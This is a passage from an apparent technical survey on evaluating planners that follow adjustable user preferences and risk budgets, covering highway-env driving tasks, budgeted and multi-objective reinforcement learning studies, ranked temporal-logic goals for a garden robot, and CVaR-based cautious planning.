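The simulator's other tasks involve different risks. In the two-way task, for example, the planner's car comes up behind three slower cars on a road with oncoming traffic. The Farama Foundation's *Two Way* page describes this as a risk management task, with a reward for progress and a separate constraint signal for safety. That would suit a user who sets a risk budget. But the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env* lists a weight for the constraint without computing the signal. The collision reward is 0, and the car earns up to 0.2 a second for driving in the oncoming lane. An experimenter who wants to test risk budgets has to define the constraint signal herself, for example as the number of seconds spent in that lane. She also has to add a time limit, since only a crash ends the episode.

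Overtaking here does involve risk, because the planner must pull out before it can see whether it will get back in time. At 30 m/s, getting from 20 metres behind a car doing 24 m/s to 20 metres ahead of it takes almost seven seconds, but the default observation covers only the next five. However, there are only two oncoming cars, which start roughly 500 metres away, and on average both have gone by after about 12 seconds. A planner that always waits that long can then overtake almost without risk, so only choices made in those 12 seconds distinguish a cautious planner from a hasty one.

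In the merging task, which tests consideration for others, the planner is already on the highway and should make room for a car coming from a ramp. According to the Farama Foundation's *Merge* page, the reward weights are 0.2 for speed and −0.5 for holding up merging traffic. In the older source code, the second weight applies to the fraction by which a merging car falls short of its desired speed. Slowing from 30 to 25 m/s lowers the planner's reward by 0.1 a second. If the merging driver wants to do 30 m/s, slowing down is worthwhile only if it lets that driver go at least 6 m/s faster for the same length of time. If a user doubles the weight on merging traffic, the planner should give way for a gain of 3 m/s.

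That older release started every car in a fixed place at a fixed speed, so a planner could succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. According to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles* page, before version 1.12 the simulated drivers in traffic also could not detect cars beyond the end of their own stretch of road, even directly in front of them. This affected merging, intersections and roundabouts, where several stretches meet. The current merge-v1 corrects the fault, so its crash rates are not comparable with those from merge-v0, which keeps the old behaviour to let researchers reproduce earlier results.

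Traffic at the intersection is random throughout the episode. After every step, the simulator tries with probability 0.6 to add a car on a random route, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.intersection_env*. The planner doesn't see where the other drivers are heading, and it controls only its own speed, which it can set to 0, 4.5 or 9 m/s. The other drivers watch for possible collisions. If two cars might collide, the one without right of way stops until the conflict is over, as the Farama Foundation's *Road regulation* page explains.

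In the default task, a crash subtracts 5 points and each second at 9 m/s adds 1. The crossing takes about nine seconds at that speed, but the episode lasts up to 13. A planner can therefore wait about four seconds for a gap and still collect nearly the same total, because it earns the speed reward later. Without discounting, the task is a better test of whether a planner can judge a gap than of whether it follows a user who is in a hurry. A shorter time limit or a small penalty for each second would make the planner trade speed against safety.

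### What the usual planners can hide

The value-iteration planner supplied with highway-env reduces the traffic to a table of predicted times to collision in each lane, assuming that every other car keeps its speed and lane. Suppose the planner's car is doing 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a car doing 24 m/s. The table predicts a collision in ten seconds, but if the car ahead soon slows to 21 m/s behind another car, the planner has only about seven. The table can also overestimate the danger of changing lanes, because it doesn't account for the driver behind braking to make room.

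Monte Carlo tree search needs no such simplification, according to the project's PyPI page, and can use the simulator itself as its model. A copy of the simulator contains every driver's exponent, desired speed and lane-change timing, so the planner can see exactly when each car will pull out. Giving the copies fresh seeds, which cures the problem of copied random numbers elsewhere, has no effect in the standard task because the simulator draws nothing after the start. (At the intersection, fresh seeds are necessary, but they don't hide the routes of cars already on the road.)

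Both planners treat the future as certain, one wrongly and the other because it has information that no real driver has. Neither can therefore accept a 5% risk for one user and refuse it for another. Each takes any fast route on which it predicts no crash, so raising the collision penalty from 1 to 10 would seldom change how it drives. The tree search may still crash so rarely that it appears to serve a cautious user well. A tester can detect the problem by varying the collision penalty and checking whether the car's speed and distance from other cars change.

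A fairer test has to hide some of the information from the planner. The `change_vehicles` function, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract*, makes a copy of the environment in which every driver has the standard exponent of 4. But the copy keeps each driver's desired speed and next lane-change decision time, which probably matter more. The experimenter could instead draw these values at random for each simulated future, within the range that fits what the planner has observed. The planner would then have to consider several possible futures, and the collision weight could affect its choice.

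### What the simulator leaves out

The default observation gives exact positions and speeds, so a planner never has to decide whether a faint shape is a car or how far to trust a poor measurement. Someone who wants to test caution in fog would have to add sensing errors.

None of the simulator's ten environments is described as having pedestrians, and the other drivers are not much like people. The simulated drivers adjust their speed 15 times a second, so at 30 m/s they travel two metres before responding to a change, while a person who takes a second to react travels 30 metres. They also never get distracted, and before moving in front of the planner's car, they calculate its response as if it were an IDM driver. A planner could learn to rely on the other drivers' prompt braking and squeeze into gaps that would be dangerous among human drivers.

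The reward doesn't account for comfort either. When the planner lowers the target speed from 30 to 25 m/s, its car starts to brake at 8.3 m/s², about as hard as in an emergency stop on a dry road. All crashes carry the same penalty, whether the cars scrape at nearly equal speeds or collide head-on, and near misses carry none. If a user cares about comfort, crash severity or near misses, the experimenter needs to add an objective, which can be computed from the recorded positions and speeds.

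## What have driving experiments with adjustable preferences found?

The two-way road in highway-env lacks a working safety signal, but Carrara and colleagues, among them the simulator's developer, built one for a similar road in 2019. Their user sets a budget $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and can change it at run time. The car should then earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost within the budget:

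$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c] \le \beta$$

$G_r$ and $G_c$ are the total discounted reward and cost over an episode. Most earlier methods for such problems fixed the budget before training. Boutilier and Lu proposed adjustable budgets in 2016, but their algorithm required a finite set of states and known transition probabilities.

### How a budget passes from step to step

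Value iteration relies on the Bellman equation, in which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. In the budgeted version, each action has two values, an expected reward and an expected cost. With each action, the agent also chooses its budget for the next step. At that step, it looks for the mix of actions that has the highest expected reward while keeping the expected cost within that budget.

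The best mix never needs more than two options. If their expected costs are $q_1 \le \beta < q_2$, the agent takes the costlier one with probability

$$p = \frac{\beta - q_1}{q_2 - q_1}.$$

Suppose staying in lane earns 10 at no cost, and overtaking earns 20 at a cost of 0.5. With a budget of 0.2, the agent should overtake 40% of the time, for an average reward of 14.

Passing a budget along would also prevent the mistake in Space Traders. A user who wants 88% of ships to succeed has a failure budget of 0.12. Going out directly uses 0.1 of it, which leaves the 90% of ships that arrive with a budget of at most 0.02/0.9, or about 0.022, for the return. A direct return fails with probability 0.1, so the agent can choose one on at most 22% of those trips, but under the threshold rule it did so every time.

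Carrara and colleagues proved that their update lacks the property that guarantees convergence in ordinary value iteration. It did converge in their experiments.

### Overtaking on a budget

The car drives on a two-lane road with two to six other vehicles that behave partly at random, with slow cars ahead and oncoming cars in the other lane. The reward in each 15-second episode is proportional to speed. The cost is the share of the episode that the car spends in the oncoming lane, so a budget of 0.2 allows it to spend 20% of the time there, and does not mean a 20% chance of a crash.

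At a budget of 1, the car moved straight into the oncoming lane and drove as fast as it could, swerving to avoid traffic. At 0, it stayed in its lane and drove slowly. At 0.2, it sometimes overtook but soon steered back.

The realised cost did not always match the budget. With a budget of 0, it averaged about 0.1, equivalent to at least 1.5 seconds in the oncoming lane. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to the agent underestimating costs, because it learns from samples and approximates the values with a neural network. The agent stayed within every budget in their other application, a spoken dialogue system where the risk is that annoyed callers hang up.

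Raising the budget may also have no effect near the top of the scale. Training used a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent decides once a second, a whole episode in the oncoming lane has a discounted cost of only 0.53, so all budgets above 0.53 would allow the same driving.

For each budgeted agent, Carrara and colleagues trained ten separate agents for comparison, with different fixed penalties on the cost. The budgeted agent did almost as well with a single network as these ten agents did together, and its results varied less over ten training seeds. It needed training data from the whole range of budgets. In a simpler maze, an agent that explored only for reward collected almost all its data in the risky corridor and then performed badly on low budgets.

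### A weight on crashes or a limit on them

Carrara and colleagues argue for budgets because a manufacturer cannot choose how often its cars crash by setting a weight. Suppose driving fast earns 10 more points than driving slowly, and a crash deducts 100 points. Suppose also that fast driving leads to a crash on 1% of trips in light traffic and 8% in dense traffic, and that slow driving never does.

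| | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Value of driving fast | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Crash rate with this weight | 1% | 8% |
| Crash rate with a 2% limit | 1% | 2% |

With the weight, the planner drives fast in both cases, and its crash rate rises eightfold even though the user's preference hasn't changed. With the limit, it drives fast on only a quarter of trips in dense traffic. Raising the penalty would not produce the same result, because the planner always drives slowly in dense traffic and never crashes when the penalty is above 125 points, and it crashes on 8% of trips when the penalty is below 125.

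But a limit can lead to odd choices. If driving fast in light traffic gained only a tenth of a point, a planner with a 2% limit would still do it because the risk is within the limit, whereas the weight would rule it out. A limit may also be impossible to meet if even slow driving is too dangerous. A weight suits someone who can decide how many points avoiding a crash is worth, while a limit suits someone who has to meet a target crash rate.

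A third option is to penalise variation in the outcome as well as a poor average. *A Risk-Averse Preview-based Q-Learning Algorithm* (Mazouchi, Nageshrao and Modares, 2021) uses a risk factor to do this in a highway planner, which then ranks a route with unpredictable outcomes below a steady one with the same average.

### Beating a policy trained on the true reward

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia use weights on a three-lane highway with the same driver models as highway-env. The objectives are speed, keeping to the rightmost lane and avoiding collisions. Their agent never sees the true reward. A scripted teacher compares pairs of short driving segments, three or six steps long, and picks the better one for a given set of weights $\mathbf{w}$. A neural network then learns a reward that predicts these choices:

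$$P(\text{segment 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{R}}_1}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{R}}_0} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{R}}_1}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{R}}_0$ and $\hat{\mathbf{R}}_1$ are the network's predicted totals for the two segments. Each round of questions covers 300 pairs under each of ten weight vectors, which gives 3,000 answers.

Mu and colleagues compare their agent, which uses a learned reward, with an "oracle" that uses the same learning algorithm but receives the true reward. After 200,000 training steps and over five seeds, the agent with the learned reward had higher expected utility and hypervolume than the oracle. The oracle's scores rose early, dropped sharply and recovered slowly. Mu and colleagues suggest that the oracle focused too much on speed and had to relearn after crashing.

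The oracle lost because it had not learned to maximise the true reward, not because that reward described the user's wishes poorly. The teacher computed every answer from the true reward, and the final scores use it too, so a perfect planner with that reward could not lose on those scores. The learned reward was apparently easier to learn from, perhaps because it penalised the steps that led to a crash as well as the crash itself. Training the oracle for longer or reshaping its reward would test this explanation.

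The scores also provide little information about careful users, because most simulated users are reckless when weights are drawn evenly, as in MO-Highway. The highway results are training curves for the two scores, so they don't show whether a higher weight on collisions led to fewer crashes.

### Safety, time and energy in a heavy truck

Pathare and colleagues ran their truck in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a 3 km stretch of highway. The other vehicles follow SUMO's standard models for keeping distance and changing lanes, so they react to the truck. Their top speeds are random, averaging 23 m/s for cars and 20 m/s for trucks. The experiment used three traffic levels: 0, 7 or 13 other vehicles in a 400-metre window around the truck.

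A driver costs €50 an hour, electricity costs €0.50 per kWh, and reaching the target earns €4.41. A collision costs €1,000, which is the owner's share of an insurance claim, so the safety objective leaves out most of the harm to other people. This collision cost still implies far more caution than highway-env's defaults. An owner who weights safety and time equally, and ignores energy, should accept an increase in crash risk of only about 0.04 percentage points to save €0.40 in wages.

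Pathare and colleagues tested 500 weight vectors, with five episodes each. They kept only policies with no collisions, then removed those that another policy beat on both costs. The ranges below cover the remaining policies that reached the target every time:

| Traffic | Average speed (m/s) | Driver cost (€) | Energy cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0–23.0 | 2.20–1.80 | 1.63–2.35 |
| Medium | 19.4–22.1 | 2.15–1.85 | 1.78–2.16 |
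| High | 18.4–20.5 | 2.17–1.95 | 1.63–1.84 |

Faster policies have lower wage costs and higher energy costs, as expected. In dense traffic, the range of wage costs is about half as wide as on an empty road, because the truck can't hold a high speed. A user's weights therefore have less effect there, even if the policy follows them perfectly.

On an empty road, the cheapest successful policy cost €3.74 in wages and energy. The calculated minimum for a truck at constant speed is €3.68, at 24 m/s. This comparison is a useful check on a task without a known Pareto front, although it works only without traffic.

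Some policies on the front barely move. On an empty road, one averages 1.6 m/s and runs out of time after using €0.16 of electricity. For a user who cares only about safety and energy, this policy is the right choice once energy has more than three quarters of the weight, because the reward for arriving is part of the safety objective. Training favored crawling further because, with a discount factor of 0.98, a reward received after 145 one-second decisions counts for only about 5% of its full value.

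The crash results are much weaker evidence. Five episodes are too few to detect a moderate crash risk, as on the four-tile lake, and the selection favours lucky policies. The published tables also list outcomes but not the weights that produced them, so readers can't check whether each user got the right policy.

A comparison with an existing method, GPI-LS with a deep Q-network, does use the weights. This baseline picks weights to train on in the same way as the new method, but it learns action values instead of using PPO. After 500,000 steps in medium traffic, the baseline's expected utility was −0.16 when each user got the best policy in the set, against 0.34 for the new method. When each user got the policy for their own weights, the baseline scored −22.7 and the new method −0.30. A collision costs a user with average weights about €333, so a crash on roughly 7% of trips would explain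 the baseline's drop. The difference between the methods may not be due to PPO alone, because the new method also has a safety filter that blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small. The baseline ran with its original code, apparently without the filter.

The filter also limits how much a user's preferences can change the driving. The truck will not move into a gap that the filter rejects, no matter how highly the user values time. Without the filter, fewer policies avoided collisions.

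### Overtaking with a learned model of traffic

A planner that copies highway-env has access to each driver's hidden settings. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a world model, a neural network that predicts future traffic, rewards and costs from what the car has observed. The car steers and accelerates for 20 seconds on a four-lane road in highway-env. The other drivers' target speeds, following distances and politeness are random in each episode.

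Ten times a second, the planner draws candidate action sequences from a learned policy, its own previous plan and a rule-based driver. It runs them through the world model for 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds, and discards any whose predicted penalty exceeds a limit. The penalty covers closeness to other cars and road edges, leaving the lane, and crashing. The planner then groups the best remaining sequences so that it doesn't average "overtake" and "stay behind" into a dangerous compromise. When the best sequences differ widely, it relies more on the rule-based driver.

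Liu and colleagues compared this planner with six others. SAC is a standard learning method without a safety limit, and SAC-Lag and CVPO add one. DreamerV3 learns a world model without a limit, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) adds a limit to that approach. The last is the rule-based driver on its own. Success means no collision, and dense traffic has three times as many cars per kilometre as light traffic:

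| Method | Success, light | Success, medium | Success, dense | Reward, light | Reward, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100% | 97.8% | 91.6% | 175.4 | 152.3 |
| SafeDreamer | 91.2% | 85.0% | 78.5% | 155.6 | 128.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 90.5% | 83.0% | 65.2% | 162.3 | 115.6 |
| SAC-Lag | 86.1% | 82.0% | 62.4% | 170.5 | 135.2 |
| CVPO | 68.4% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 165.2 | 120.4 |
| SAC | 89.0% | 81.0% | 58.0% | 178.5 | 125.8 |
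| Rule-based driver | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | – |

The new planner was the safest of the learned methods, but the rule-based driver did not crash at any traffic density. Liu and colleagues report no reward or cost for the rule-based driver, so it is unknown how much speed it gave up for that safety. It also had an advantage because the surrounding traffic follows the same two models it uses.

The budget is fixed, so the user has no control over the planner's level of risk. The budget is also only an upper limit and did not keep that level constant, as the new planner's average cost rose from 8.2 in light traffic to 17.8 in dense traffic. A next experiment could change the budget at run time, since the planner applies it to each set of candidate sequences, but the learned policy that supplies some of those sequences would still reflect the budget from training. Liu and colleagues leave personal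 driver profiles to future work.

### Preferences in richer simulators

CARLA adds camera images, weather, junctions and roundabouts. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one policy in CARLA with adjustable weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness (*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*). CARLA controls the other cars, which obey speed limits, and the experiment ignores traffic lights.

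The experiments tested whether the weights changed the driving. They set one weight at several levels, drew the others at random and ran 20 episodes at each level. A higher weight on speed raised the average speed, while a higher weight on comfort lowered it and reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A higher weight on aggressiveness increased both jerk and acceleration. A higher weight on efficiency had little effect on speed and lowered acceleration slightly. These measurements are easier to interpret than hypervolume because a passenger would notice the differences. But the weights must add up to one, so part of each effect may come from the other weights getting smaller.

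The user can't adjust collision avoidance, which is part of a core reward that is the same for everyone. That reward also covers staying on the road and following the route. This is sensible for a product, but it means the experiment tests driving style and not how much risk a user will accept to arrive sooner.

In MetaDrive, another driving simulator, the SafeDreamer experiment compared a limit on cost, the number of steps spent in a collision or off the road, with a penalty in the reward. With the limit, the car always arrived and had an average cost of 2.2. PPO with a penalty arrived 72% of the time with a cost of 14.1. The two agents also used different learning methods, so the limit may not explain the difference. Training and testing used the same road, and only the vehicles' starting positions changed. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) returns to the adjustable budget and trains policies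 on recordings of nine MetaDrive tasks.

PufferDrive is fast enough for self-play, in which copies of the policy drive all the cars and learn together. Each copy can have its own reward weights, so the cars react to each other and drive in different styles. The approach comes from Gigaflow, a simulator whose policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the approach in PufferDrive. The policies did not drive as well as Gigaflow's, but changing their reward weights produced the intended variety of behaviour.

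Other self-play studies train policies on many preferences but test only one. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), each car gets random reward weights during training, but the test uses a single "careful-driver" setting. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) likewise tests its conditioned policies only at a neutral setting. These scores show how well one kind of user would fare, and a policy that ignored its preference input could get the same scores.

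Whether other traffic reacts to the tested car matters more when preferences vary. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play* uses 10,000 recorded traffic scenes in which the policy controls all 32 vehicles, so they all react to one another. Its transfer tests use log replay, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. If a cautious user's car drives more slowly than the recorded driver did, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have braked. Log replay can therefore penalise a planner for following a preference that differs from the recorded driver's. *Scaling Self-Play* has a milder form of this problem, since its cars react but its pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded paths.

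### How far rankings carry over

Even within highway-env, the ranking of methods can change with traffic density. In Liu and colleagues' results, SAC earned the highest reward in light traffic but ranked fourth of the six learned methods in dense traffic. The new planner and SafeDreamer, however, were the two safest learned methods at every density.

SafeDreamer's results allow a rough comparison between MetaDrive and highway-env. With its limit on cost, it drove more safely than its rivals in MetaDrive and more safely than DreamerV3 in highway-env. But it reached its destination every time in MetaDrive and crashed in more than a fifth of dense highway-env episodes, so a success rate in one simulator is a poor guide to performance in the other.

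The truck study shows that a method that does well on benchmarks can still serve users badly in a driving simulation. Pathare and colleagues adopted GPI-LS partly because it had done well on standard multi-objective tasks. In SUMO, the original version lost an average of about €23 in weighted value per trip, on a trip worth €4.41.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) provides the strongest evidence on how changes in traffic affect planners. Planners trained by self-play with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among copies of themselves, but they did among cars that follow IDM, the speed model in highway-env. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not eliminate this difference. A planner trained in highway-env would face the opposite change, from IDM traffic to less uniform traffic. None of these studies tests the same preference-conditioned policy in both kinds of traffic.

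## How are ranked goals and adjustable caution tested?

In the driving experiments, users expressed their preferences as numbers, either weights or a budget for risk. Some users can't do this but can say which of two results they prefer, though for some pairs they may have no answer. They may also care about the order of events, which a weighted sum of totals doesn't capture. If each type of flower in a garden earns its own reward, a robot that pollinates tulips and then daisies collects the same totals as one that pollinates the daisies first.

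### First tulips, then daisies

Rahmani and colleagues test this kind of preference in a simulated garden, where a bee robot pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Tulips have the shortest lives, so the owner, Bob, distinguishes four outcomes:

- $p_1$: tulips first, then at least one other type
- $p_2$: two types, starting with daisies or orchids
- $p_3$: only tulips
- $p_4$: only daisies, only orchids, or nothing

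Bob likes $p_1$ best and $p_4$ least. He leaves $p_2$ and $p_3$ unranked.

The robot has enough charge for 12 time steps. It can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a randomly moving bird enters its cell. The weather starts dry. Rain starts on the next step with probability 0.2, and this probability rises by 0.2 with each dry step. In one version of the test, the robot's moves always work. In the noisy version, it goes where intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends up somewhere else, but never in the opposite direction.

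The planner needs each outcome as a formula in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "until" and "eventually". The formula for $p_1$ is

$$(\neg d \wedge \neg o)\;\mathsf{U}\;\big(t \wedge \bigcirc\Diamond(d \vee o)\big)$$

where $t$, $d$ and $o$ mean that the robot pollinates tulips, daisies or orchids. It says that there are no daisies or orchids until the tulips, and that daisies or orchids follow at some later time.

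A program turns the four formulas into an automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them as events happen. The garden's automaton needs six states: nothing yet, tulips only, daisies only, orchids only, tulips followed by another type, and daisies or orchids followed by another type. The first flower matters most, because a robot that starts with daisies can no longer reach $p_1$ or $p_3$.

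The planner combines the automaton with its model of the garden, so that each state records the robot's progress as well as its surroundings. (Adding past rewards to the state serves the same purpose when utility is non-linear.) The garden model has 10,460 states and the combined model has 36,649. Noise adds no states, but it raises the number of transitions from 280,643 to 779,396 in the garden model and from 946,467 to 2,628,508 in the combined model.

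### When is one policy better than another?

No policy can guarantee $p_1$, so the planner has to compare probability distributions over outcomes. Take a simpler case with three outcomes, in which a user likes A best and leaves B and C unranked:

| Policy | A | B | C | A or B | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

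For each outcome, the planner computes the probability of getting that outcome or a better one, shown in the columns for A, "A or B" and "A or C". One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in all three columns and better in at least one. Policy 1 dominates policy 3. Neither policy 1 nor policy 2 dominates the other, because the user hasn't said whether B is better than C. A "most preferred" policy is one that no other policy dominates, so there can be many. Even a complete ranking can leave several, since it doesn't settle the choice between a certain middling outcome and a gamble on the best and the worst.

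This rule is called the weak stochastic ordering. Rahmani and colleagues also use a variant, weak\*, which looks at the probability of avoiding each outcome and everything worse. A third rule, the strong ordering, requires a policy to pass both kinds of comparison and sometimes more. In one of their examples, *a* is the best outcome, *d* is the worst, and *b* and *c* are unranked in between:

| Policy | a | b | c | d |
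|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daring | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Steady | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The daring policy dominates under the weak ordering because it has a better chance of *a* and ties on the other comparisons. The steady policy dominates under weak\* because it is better at avoiding *d*. Neither dominates under the strong ordering. Two testers using the same user's ranking could therefore reach opposite verdicts, so a test has to specify which ordering it uses.

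### What the garden robot did

The planner treats these probabilities as the objectives of a multi-objective MDP. Under the weak ordering, they are the probabilities of $p_1$, of $p_1$ or $p_2$, and of $p_1$ or $p_3$. Rahmani and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight vectors for each ordering and computed the best policy for each vector. These are four of the policies for the robot whose moves always work:

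| Weights on the three objectives | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.141, 0.541, 0.318 | 0.068 | 0.806 | 0.119 | 0.007 |
| 0.207, 0.484, 0.309 | 0.201 | 0.357 | 0.432 | 0.010 |
| 0.428, 0.223, 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.011 | 0.741 | 0.009 |
| 0.742, 0.208, 0.050 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.547 | 0.021 |

The probability of $p_1$ never exceeds about 0.24, however much weight it has. Achieving $p_1$ takes at least 12 steps, which uses the robot's whole charge, so any delay from the bird or the rain makes it impossible. A failed attempt often still achieves $p_3$, because the robot has already reached the tulips.

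None of the 1,000 policies dominated another. This is more a check on the program than evidence for the method, because a policy that maximises a sum with positive weights cannot be dominated.

The weights also rank $p_2$ against $p_3$, which Bob declined to do. An episode that ends in $p_1$ counts towards all three objectives, so it is worth 1. With the weights in the first row, $p_2$ is worth 0.541 and $p_3$ is worth 0.318, so $p_2$ ranks higher. The random weights produce several reasonable policies, but somebody still has to choose one.

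With equal weights, noise changes the best policy completely:

| Robot and ordering | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, any ordering | 0.241 | 0.053 | 0.699 | 0.007 |
| Noisy, weak | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| Noisy, strong | 0.002 | 0.931 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Noisy, weak\* | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

The exact robot heads for the tulips. The noisy one would rarely finish $p_1$ in time, so it almost always settles for $p_2$. A planner that ignored the noise would still go for the tulips, so a tester could catch the mistake. With equal weights, an episode that ends in $p_2$ or $p_3$ is worth a third as much as one that ends in $p_1$ under the weak ordering, half as much under the strong ordering and two thirds as much under weak\*. The robot therefore has the most reason to risk trying for $p_1$ under the weak ordering and the least under weak\*.

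A planner can also avoid comparing probabilities. *Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) describes such a planner for a cleaning robot on a 5-by-5 grid with random movement. The robot looks for opportunities to improve on the outcome it can already secure. One version accepts any positive probability of improvement, and the other requires certainty. Neither needs weights, but the first treats a 1% chance of improvement the same as a 99% chance.

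### The work behind a ranked-goal test

The experimenter has to build the whole model by hand, including the bird's habits and the probability of rain. The garden planner has the exact numbers, so the test doesn't show how it would perform with a wrong forecast.

Size is the other difficulty. In *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022) needed about 40 minutes to build the models for the noisy robot. The later version took about 5 seconds on a faster computer, but better code can't stop the models from growing as goals are added. The automaton combines a smaller one for each goal, so ten goals with two states each can produce up to 1,024 states. The number of objectives can also grow quickly. With ten outcomes, none ranked against another, the weak ordering has 10 objectives and the strong ordering has 1,022.

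Writing the formulas would be hard for a gardener. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn the garden's automaton from comparisons between sequences of events. With 200 sequences, each compared with half of the others, their method recovered the correct automaton in 9 of 10 trials. This took at least roughly 10,000 comparisons, far more than a person would be willing to make, and a program supplied the answers.

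*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) extends the same kind of automaton to stochastic games. The garden results all come from overlapping groups of researchers, so independent replication would make them more convincing.

### Caution as a single number

A user may have only one goal but care how badly things could go. A risk budget limits the average cost, and a threshold like the one in Space Traders limits how often the ship fails. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the bad outcomes are. It is the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. Suppose a route has five possible scores:

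| Score | −20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The average score is 13. The worst 20% of trips score −20 or 0, so the CVaR at $\tau = 0.2$ is −10. The worst 30% also include a third of the trips that score 10:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.3} = \frac{0.1 \times (-20) + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10}{0.3} \approx -3.3$$

At $\tau = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\tau$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst outcome, so the user can set her caution by choosing $\tau$. If another route always scores 8, she should take it when $\tau$ is below 0.75 and take the risky route when $\tau$ is above 0.75. A weighted sum of average outcomes can't represent this caution, because it treats two routes with the same averages as equal even if one varies much more.

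There are two ways to apply CVaR over several steps. Static CVaR is calculated over complete runs, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes it as the expected return over the worst fraction of trajectories. Nested CVaR applies the same calculation at every step. For example, a traveller might face two fair coin tosses, each of which costs her 10 if it comes up tails. At $\tau = 0.5$, static CVaR gives a cost of 15, the average over the worst half of complete runs. Nested CVaR gives 20, because the worst half of each toss is tails. Nested CVaR is more pessimistic, but a planner can compute it one step at a time.

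Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, built two tree-search planners that optimise nested CVaR. These planners keep the whole distribution of results for each action, because a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0 have the same average. The team tested them on five tasks with random outcomes in which the best choice on average differs from the cautious one. One is a grid with a short route along a cliff, where wind can blow the agent off, and another is a maze with a guard on the shortest path.

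The new planners did better in their worst runs and had fewer disasters, while the ordinary planners kept taking the short, risky routes. The ordinary planners remained competitive on average return, which they are designed to maximise. The comparison therefore shows that averages alone are not enough to serve a cautious user, but it does not show that ordinary tree search is bad at searching. The scores also use static CVaR, which differs slightly from the quantity the new planners optimised.

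*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adds a similar risk setting to three planners for tasks with hidden state. On benchmark tasks, the cautious versions had lower tail risk than the ordinary ones.

### MoMo: a dial from 0 to 1

*MoMo*, the May 2026 planner with a caution setting from 0 (safest) to 1 (most direct), learns from recorded routes that cover three or four levels of risk. It uses them to build an internal map that places states close together if one soon follows the other, and the user's setting reshapes this map. To plan a route, it calculates waypoints on the map between the start and the goal, then finds the recorded state nearest to each.

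The experiments cover six tasks. The score below is the rank correlation between the setting and the average cost of the plan, where cost mostly reflects closeness to obstacles. The rival methods add the setting to the description of the state:

| Task | MoMo | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, four obstacles | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Point robot, map of varying risk | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Point robot, apartment | 0.91 | 0.96 |
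| Four-legged robot, apartment | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Drone circling a safe column | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Robot arm lifting a cube past a gate | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Lower settings generally gave safer plans. For example, the robot took a wide detour around the four obstacles at low settings and a more direct path at high ones. A competing method had a higher correlation in the apartment tasks, but its waypoints matched the recorded routes much less closely on the four-legged robot.

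However, these results provide little evidence about how planners handle chance. The program that planned the recorded routes for the point and four-legged robots assumed that every move on its grid would work. The test scores only the planned waypoints, so gusts and slips cannot affect the scores. The variety comes from the different levels of risk in the recordings.

MoMo uses CVaR to label its recordings (except for the robot arm), but it applies the measure to the highest-cost tenth of the steps within one route instead of the worst tenth of many possible runs. A predictable route close to a wall therefore counts as risky. The label also doesn't reflect how long danger lasts beyond that tenth, so a route with a cost of 0.8 for 20 of its 100 steps and no cost for the rest gets the same label as one with a cost of 0.8 at every step. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate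 Cost* (2026) has a related limitation, because its step-by-step measure may underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different steps are strongly correlated.

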